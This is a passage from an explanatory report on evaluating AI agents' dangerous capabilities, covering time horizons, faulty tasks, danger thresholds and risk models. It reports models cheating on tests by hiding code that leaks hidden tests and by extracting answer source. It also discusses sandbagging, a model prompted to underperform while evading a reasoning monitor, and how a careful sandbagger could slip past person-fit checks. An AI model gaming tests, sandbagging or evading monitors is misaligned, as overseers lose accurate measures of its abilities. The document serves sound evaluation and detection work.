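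The task with the missing parameter also shows how faults can overlap. Only 9% of attempts succeeded, so it looks nearly impossible, but GPT-5.2 solved it using outside knowledge. A residual based on the average over all agents can't reveal that, so the evaluator should also look for individual agents that succeed where similarly capable agents fail.

METR recommends simpler checks that need no prediction model. An agent that does much better on one task than on others of similar difficulty may have found a flaw in it. Scores that vary widely between runs, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous, that the software sometimes crashes or that a lucky guess can score highly.

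### When successes come from cheating

METR (2026) began a time-horizon evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

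The 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A simplified example shows how one rule can have such a large effect. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths. It cheats in two of the 4-hour attempts and four of the 16-hour attempts. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the results gives:

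| Treatment of cheating attempts | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 hours |
| Leave out | 8 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 7 hours |
| Count as successes | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 49 hours |

Only six of the 30 results change, but the 50% horizon becomes twelve times longer. The changed results are on the longer tasks, so they flatten the curve, which reaches 50% only well beyond the longest tasks. The 80% horizon stays at about one hour under all three rules because the agent didn't cheat on the short tasks.

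Leaving out the cheating attempts can remove the most informative results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure measures what the agent achieved within the rules, but it can understate the agent's ability, because an agent that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

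A better solution is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks with instructions that state clearly what is forbidden. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. If there is no time for this, the evaluator should report the result under all three rules. Undetected cheating counts as success under each of them, so someone has to read the transcripts of successful runs, especially on the longest tasks.

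A loophole can also make a whole benchmark unusable. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### When failures come from the setup

METR's guidelines suggest plotting an agent's success rate against task difficulty. The curve should start near 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero as tasks get harder. If the agent often fails tasks that are easy for its general level, the elicitation (the effort to bring out its best performance) is probably weak.

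The guidelines distinguish two main kinds of failure. Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point, have no obvious fix. The evaluator should try to reduce both kinds on a separate set of practice tasks, but correct only spurious failures in the final test, by repairing the problem and rerunning the task, letting the agent continue from that point, or counting the run as a success.

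This prevents a trivial obstacle from hiding a dangerous ability, but it gives the evaluator a lot of discretion. METR therefore says that decisions about which runs to repeat or exclude should not lower the total score. It also recommends that evaluators read every run that scored below the maximum and write down why it did. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

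### Deliberate underperformance and person-fit

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A developer could train a model to sandbag, or a model could do so without anyone intending it. Schools and testing companies use person-fit statistics to look for the related problems of cheating and careless answers. These statistics measure how well one test-taker's pattern of answers fits an item response model. Someone who fails easy questions but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern, even if the total score looks normal.

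One of the most popular of these statistics is l_z. It starts from the log-likelihood of the results,

l = Σ [x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p)],

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and p is the chance of success that the model predicts at the test-taker's estimated ability. Subtracting the expected value of l and dividing by its standard deviation gives l_z. A strongly negative value means that the pattern is much less likely than usual.

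Suppose an agent's predicted chances on six tasks are 95%, 90%, 70%, 30%, 10% and 5%. The chances add up to three, so under the Rasch model any agent that passes three of the six gets this same ability estimate:

| Pattern | 95% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 5% | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the three easiest | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0.9 |
| Fails easy tasks, passes hard ones | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | −6.4 |

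The evaluator still needs a cut-off. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that l_z doesn't follow a standard normal distribution when the ability is an estimate, though its users often assumed it did. It is safer to compare the agent with many others that took the same test.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They used 196 harmful requests, counted a refusal as the correct response, and set the cut-off to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models. They then told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every request, only to the type of harm the model handled worst, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase.

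Person-fit flagged 90% of the runs that targeted one type of harm and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. A model that changes its behaviour on all requests looks much like an ordinary model with a different ability. A second check, which compared each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model, caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each type of run.

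These results are encouraging, but they come from models that were told to pretend to be safer than they were, rather than to hide a skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a model trained to vary its answers more cleverly might be harder to catch. The comparison with an earlier estimate is also impossible for a new model unless the developer has results from earlier in its training.

A flag isn't proof of sandbagging either. If two of 100 models sandbag selectively, a check with these error rates would usually flag both, along with about ten honest models. Some honest models also have unusual response patterns. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, tested 71 models on medical questions and found that some models' responses were insensitive to difficulty.

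### What person-fit misses

The most worrying strategy for a dangerous-capability evaluation would be to pass every task up to a chosen level and fail everything above it. In the six-task example, an agent that could pass five tasks but deliberately passes only the easiest three produces the first row of the table, with an l_z of 0.9. This value is normal because person-fit compares an agent with its own estimated ability, which the deliberate failures have already lowered.

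A cut-off this sharp could look suspicious on a longer test, because l_z would be unusually high (about 2.8 with ten tasks at each of the six levels). But the usual check flags only low values, and honest agents can also have sharp cut-offs if they solve each task either reliably or not at all. A careful sandbagger could also avoid a high l_z by failing as often at each level as a weaker agent would.

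Another approach is to check whether a model scores below chance on multiple-choice questions. Someone guessing on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and would get 14 or fewer less than 1% of the time. A score that low suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test, which comes from clinical psychology, on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the test didn't work as intended.

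*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) uses that preference as the warning sign. It shuffles the options and checks whether the model keeps choosing the same positions or the same content, but acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate an honest distribution of answers. Neither test transfers easily to agent tasks, which usually have no answer options.

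Evaluators with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can check for sandbagging without relying on the pattern of its answers. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) added random noise to the weights. Ordinary models got steadily worse as the noise increased, but sandbagging models sometimes improved, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the skill. Improvement is strong grounds for suspicion, but a model that doesn't improve may still be sandbagging, particularly on long tasks, where noise could ruin the agent's work before it revealed any hidden skill.

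Active elicitation, including further training on similar tasks, also makes it harder for a model to hide an ability. METR suggests checking the evaluation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't recover the ability without the password, they shouldn't put much weight on a low score from a model that might be sandbagging.

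### A checklist before using the ratings

1. Have someone solve each task in the top stratum from the instructions alone, and review every task that no agent has solved.
2. Look for tests that reject correct solutions, and read some successful runs to find tests that accept incomplete ones.
3. Investigate tasks that are much easier or harder than expected, and try new versions of any that may be familiar.
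4. Read the longest successful runs for cheating, close any loopholes and rerun the tasks, or report the score under all three rules.
5. Investigate failures on easy tasks, fix the spurious ones and record the reason for the rest.
6. Check person-fit and compare the agent with earlier versions, but don't treat a normal result as evidence that it isn't sandbagging.
7. Refit the difficulty ratings after removing or repairing tasks, because each fault may have shifted the ratings of the others.

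## Judging how near a danger threshold is

After checking the tasks and scores, the evaluator has to judge whether the agent has crossed a danger threshold and, if not, how soon a later agent might. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but that failures never set an upper bound. A better scaffold or further training might turn a failure into a success. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. When a later project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% with one attempt per flaw and 100% with several.

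Failures are still evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the evaluators tried compared with whoever might misuse the system. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, for example because only they can train the model further. Evaluators would lose that advantage if someone stole or published the model's weights. Harm from an agent acting on its own is harder to rule out, since the agent may use abilities that no evaluator found.

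### One goal and three sets of results

Suppose the target goal is to break into a company's network and copy protected data. It has four stages: getting in, gaining wider access, reaching the protected server, and copying the data before the defenders respond. The evaluator has good reason to think that every route includes all four. Each agent gets 50 attempts at each stage, starting from a correct state, and 20 end-to-end runs on a realistic, defended network:

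| Agent | Getting in | Wider access | Protected server | Copying | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 0 of 20 |
| B | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 0 of 20 |
| C | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 6 of 20 |

Agent A's failures at the protected server are evidence that it can't achieve the goal. They imply that its chance of passing that stage is at most about 6%, and its chance of achieving the whole goal can't be higher because the goal depends on that stage. But an attacker who can try 20 times would still have up to a 70% chance of at least one success. The evaluator would need about 1,200 failures in a row to bring that 70% below 5%.

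The result is also less reassuring if a person could do that stage for the agent, because A succeeds at the other three stages often enough to finish the task about half the time. The result doesn't show that the next agent will be safe either, because A lacks only one skill, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system might learn a missing skill from information it sees during a run.

Agent B is good at every stage, and multiplying its success rates for the stages predicts that 46% of end-to-end runs will succeed. At that rate, it would fail all 20 of its runs only about once in 200,000 times, so it must have trouble joining the stages. B hasn't shown the dangerous capability, but it might need only a better scaffold to do so. The developer should start preparing safeguards and find out where the full runs fail.

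Agent C has achieved the goal, so the evaluator no longer has to infer the capability from results on parts of the task. C's true success rate could still be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The main uncertainty is how closely the test network resembles a real target. AISI's cyber ranges had no active defenders, so completing one is weaker evidence than C's result.

### Turning a curve into a level

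Thresholds in safety policies usually refer to a level of capability, so evaluators need a way to get from many success rates to one level. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a simple method, which the company recommends applying to each capability separately:

1. Sort the tests into difficulty levels, with a different set of tests at each level.
2. Run every test several times and calculate the success rate at each level.
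3. Plot success against difficulty. The curve usually has an easy zone near 100%, a middle zone where success falls, and a boundary beyond which the agent almost always fails.
4. Choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and read off the difficulty at which the curve crosses it.

Two invented agents show what the last step leaves out:

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Crosses 10% | Crosses 50% |
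|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 98% | 90% | 45% | 15% | 3% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| E | 70% | 40% | 20% | 15% | 3% | 4.4 | 1.7 |

The agents have the same level with a 10% cut-off, although D is much more reliable on easier tasks. Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information, but argues that decision-makers often need one. A 10% cut-off makes sense when an attacker can keep trying, but a higher one would be better for an attack that allows only one attempt.

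The decimals also suggest more precision than the results support, so it would be more honest to report D's level as "between levels 4 and 5". If D's 15% at level 4 represents 6 successes in 40 attempts, three fewer successes would lower its level from 4.4 to 3.9. And if experts assigned the levels, the steps between them may not be equal.

The evaluator then compares the system's levels with those the threat requires. Irregular gives each route to a threat its own set of minimum requirements, and a system poses the risk if it meets any one set. For example, one route into a large network might need level 3 at deceiving employees and level 3 at moving between machines. Another might need level 4 at exploiting software flaws and level 3 at moving between machines. An agent with level 5 at deception, level 4 at exploitation and level 2 at movement meets neither set. A successor that is one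 level better at movement would meet both.

The method does not cover how to set the minimum requirements, which is the hardest question. Irregular leaves that to threat modelling tailored to each organisation. The comparison also assumes that an agent with each ability can combine them, but Agent B could not.

### From benchmark tasks to real attacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to estimate the harm itself instead of stopping at a level. Their method, developed at the organisation SaferAI and published in December 2025, has six steps:

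1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from past incidents and expert advice.
4. For each number that AI might change, choose a relevant benchmark and rank its tasks by difficulty.
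5. Ask experts how the number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by repeatedly drawing values from the experts' ranges, which gives a distribution of possible annual damage.

In Step 5, experts link benchmark performance to real-world risk. An expert might suppose that a certain coding task is the hardest one a model can solve, then estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a certain type of malware. "Hardest" means that the model solves this task more than nine times out of ten, solves the easier ones too, and mostly fails on anything harder. The experts repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They first estimate alone, then discuss their answers and revise them.

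In a made-up example, 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 40%, so 6% of attempts succeed. Each success causes $2 million in damage, for a total of $24 million a year. Experts judge that a model able to solve the third of the five benchmark tasks would raise the number of attempts to six a year per group and the success rates to 40%, 60% and 50%. The chance of success would double to 12%, and the expected damage would triple to $72 million a year.

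Most of the $48 million in added damage depends on the experts' belief that a model that can solve the benchmark task would also help with the real steps. If the model only helped the groups work faster, their success rate would stay at 6% and the added damage would be $12 million.

The checks that Murray and colleagues report don't test this belief directly. In one, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can spot bad estimates, but the check involved only one reviewer and probabilities for attacks without AI. In another, language models playing the part of experts gave estimates that differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks of the same ability, though both estimates could be wrong in the same way.

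The wording of the question also causes problems, because real agents often fail a task and solve one rated harder, so there may be no single "hardest task" to look up. A model that solves a task 80% of the time doesn't meet the 90% requirement, but it would still be very useful to an attacker who can retry. The method also uses only one benchmark for each number, which Murray and colleagues admit is insufficient for complex abilities. If evaluators failed to bring out a model's full ability, every number in the calculation would be too low.

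A better test would compare the estimates with what happens. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before controlled studies of how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. They also suggest looking for a real-world sign that one of their models predicts, a large rise in the number of ransomware attacks of one type per group once AI models reach the ceiling of a benchmark called BountyBench. Security firms should be able to see an increase of that size, but they might struggle to prove that AI caused it. Until such tests are done, the method is most useful for showing which assumptions strongly affect the result, and I would not base a release decision on its dollar figures.

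### What developers do when their tests saturate

Developers faced this problem repeatedly in 2026 because their models had reached the ceiling of many existing tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows one response. The company's framework has two danger levels for biology. A model is rated "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and "Critical" if it could help experts create new threats or do the whole job without people.

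OpenAI uses four tests for the High level, mostly about solving problems in laboratory work, and compares the scores with those of human experts. The card gives these results for three of them:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
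| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. On the hands-on test, it exceeded the threshold of 48 only because refusals counted as successes. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and 16 refusals raised its score to 54. This rule is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a model, but it can make safer behaviour look like greater capability.

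OpenAI thinks two of the four tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. For the Critical level, it is already retiring two of its three older tests and has added three new ones, for a total of four. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

That conclusion relies on low scores, which OpenAI describes as a lower bound on what the model can do. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but OpenAI said it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did.

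In cybersecurity, OpenAI acted before it was certain. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. By the release on September 3, it had concluded that Astra had reached that level, so waiting for proof would have lost it about four weeks.

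Anthropic has relied more on comparisons and staff judgement. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat the best human performance on every task in Anthropic's suite for automated AI research, so the suite could no longer show how close the model was to the threshold. Anthropic instead judged that the model could not yet replace its research scientists and engineers, and that human rather than AI research explained why progress was faster than the earlier trend. It held this view with less confidence than for any previous model.

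In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers and on the expected trendline. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found the new model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one is quick, and a model that is weaker than a safe one in every relevant way should be safe too. But a model that is weaker overall can still be dangerously strong in one area, and any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. Being on the trendline isn't reassuring if the trend leads to the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check a judgement about whether a model could replace a company's staff.

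Harder tests can make differences between models visible again. According to R&D World, in Anthropic's tests on real software, run without safeguards, Claude Mythos produced a full working exploit for 70.8% of targets in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Whether to build the hardest test first

Evaluators disagree about whether to raise the difficulty step by step or to build the decisive test before agents come close to passing it. The step-by-step approach is cheaper and usually safer, because a set of questions costs far less than a realistic attack exercise or a laboratory trial and doesn't require letting an agent attempt something dangerous. This approach also shows a trend, whereas agents may score zero on a decisive test until shortly before they reach the threshold.

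The case for starting with the hardest test is that easier ones may never justify costly action. If an agent fails an easy test, people reasonably conclude that it is safe. If it passes, they can say that the test was too easy, and evaluators write a harder one. A developer could repeat this until an agent is dangerous without getting a result that everyone accepts as a reason to stop.

Coefficient Giving wants tests that can "rule in" a risk, meaning that a strong score would be compelling evidence of the ability to cause serious harm. It suggests tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. In biology, the decisive test might be a controlled trial in which non-experts attempt a harmless version of the full task, half with AI help and half with only the internet. Such a trial is slow and expensive, and people would still have to agree on what success rate is alarming.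 If both groups did well, the task would be worryingly easy even without AI.

Bova and colleagues modelled the choice as dividing a limited budget. If evaluators test only just beyond what today's agents can do, their estimate of the danger falls further behind the true level over time. If they test only at the threshold, they can't track the trend, and years of zero scores may persuade funders that the work isn't needed.

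In one simulation, the threshold is at 5 on a ten-point scale of danger. A modest testing programme that covers the whole scale equally misses the crossing just under 10% of the time. If its coverage drops sharply above 6, it misses the crossing 40% of the time. A programme with the same drop but four times the sensitivity below 6 misses the crossing only about 10% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why tests need to continue well past the threshold, particularly when individual tests are unreliable.

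Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two kinds of test. The decisive test takes longest to design, so evaluators should start work on it early, then use the graded tasks to judge when it is worth running. They should write down in advance which result would trigger which action. They can then replace an easy test for good reasons, as OpenAI did, without moving the threshold after seeing the score.

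### How much warning to expect

Graded tasks can give a rough estimate of when agents will reach the target difficulty. If an agent's time horizon is H now, the target goal takes a skilled person G hours, and horizons double every D months, then

months of warning = D × log₂(G/H).

Suppose the target takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks. On tasks that resemble it, today's best agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which are the values METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 on its own suite. The agent is then 5.1 doublings from succeeding half the time and 8.4 doublings from succeeding 80% of the time. The table uses four doubling times from earlier sections:

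| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Months to 50% success | Months to 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Mock competition mathematics | 15 | 25 |
| 131 days | METR's new suite, since 2023 | 22 | 36 |
| 165 days | METR's old suite, since 2023 | 27 | 46 |
| 6 months | *BRIDGE* | 30 | 51 |

The estimate ranges from just over one year to more than four, depending on the doubling time and the success rate that counts as dangerous. A lower success rate shortens it further. If a 10% success rate counts as dangerous, the agent would already have passed the target, because METR's logistic curve puts its horizon at over 450 hours. Such a long extrapolation depends heavily on the choice of curve. But a report that gives "15 to 30 months" should still state that the range applies only to 50% success.

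An error in the starting horizon matters less. If the agent's true horizon is twice the measured one, agents reach the threshold one doubling time sooner, which is three to six months in this example.

The developer also needs time to act. If stronger security takes a year to build, work has to start a year before agents reach the threshold. If the 50% horizon doubles every three months, it will be 25 hours when work has to start, which is about three months away for this agent. If it doubles every six months, it will be 100 hours, which is about 18 months away. Since nobody knows the doubling time for a new threat in advance, the cautious choice is to set the alarm at 25 hours.

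All of these estimates assume that agents will pass easier tasks well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this assumption can fail. The gap may be smaller than expected, so that agents cross it between two scheduled evaluations, or the warning signs and the dangerous ability may appear together. A new scaffold can cause either failure without a new model, as the jump from 5% to 71% showed. Evaluators should therefore retest after major scaffold improvements as well as after each new model.

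A late discovery is less serious for misuse, because the developer can still decide not to release the model. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful model with harmful aims could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use, before the final evaluation. To guard against that risk, the developer needs a warning from an earlier model or from tests during training.
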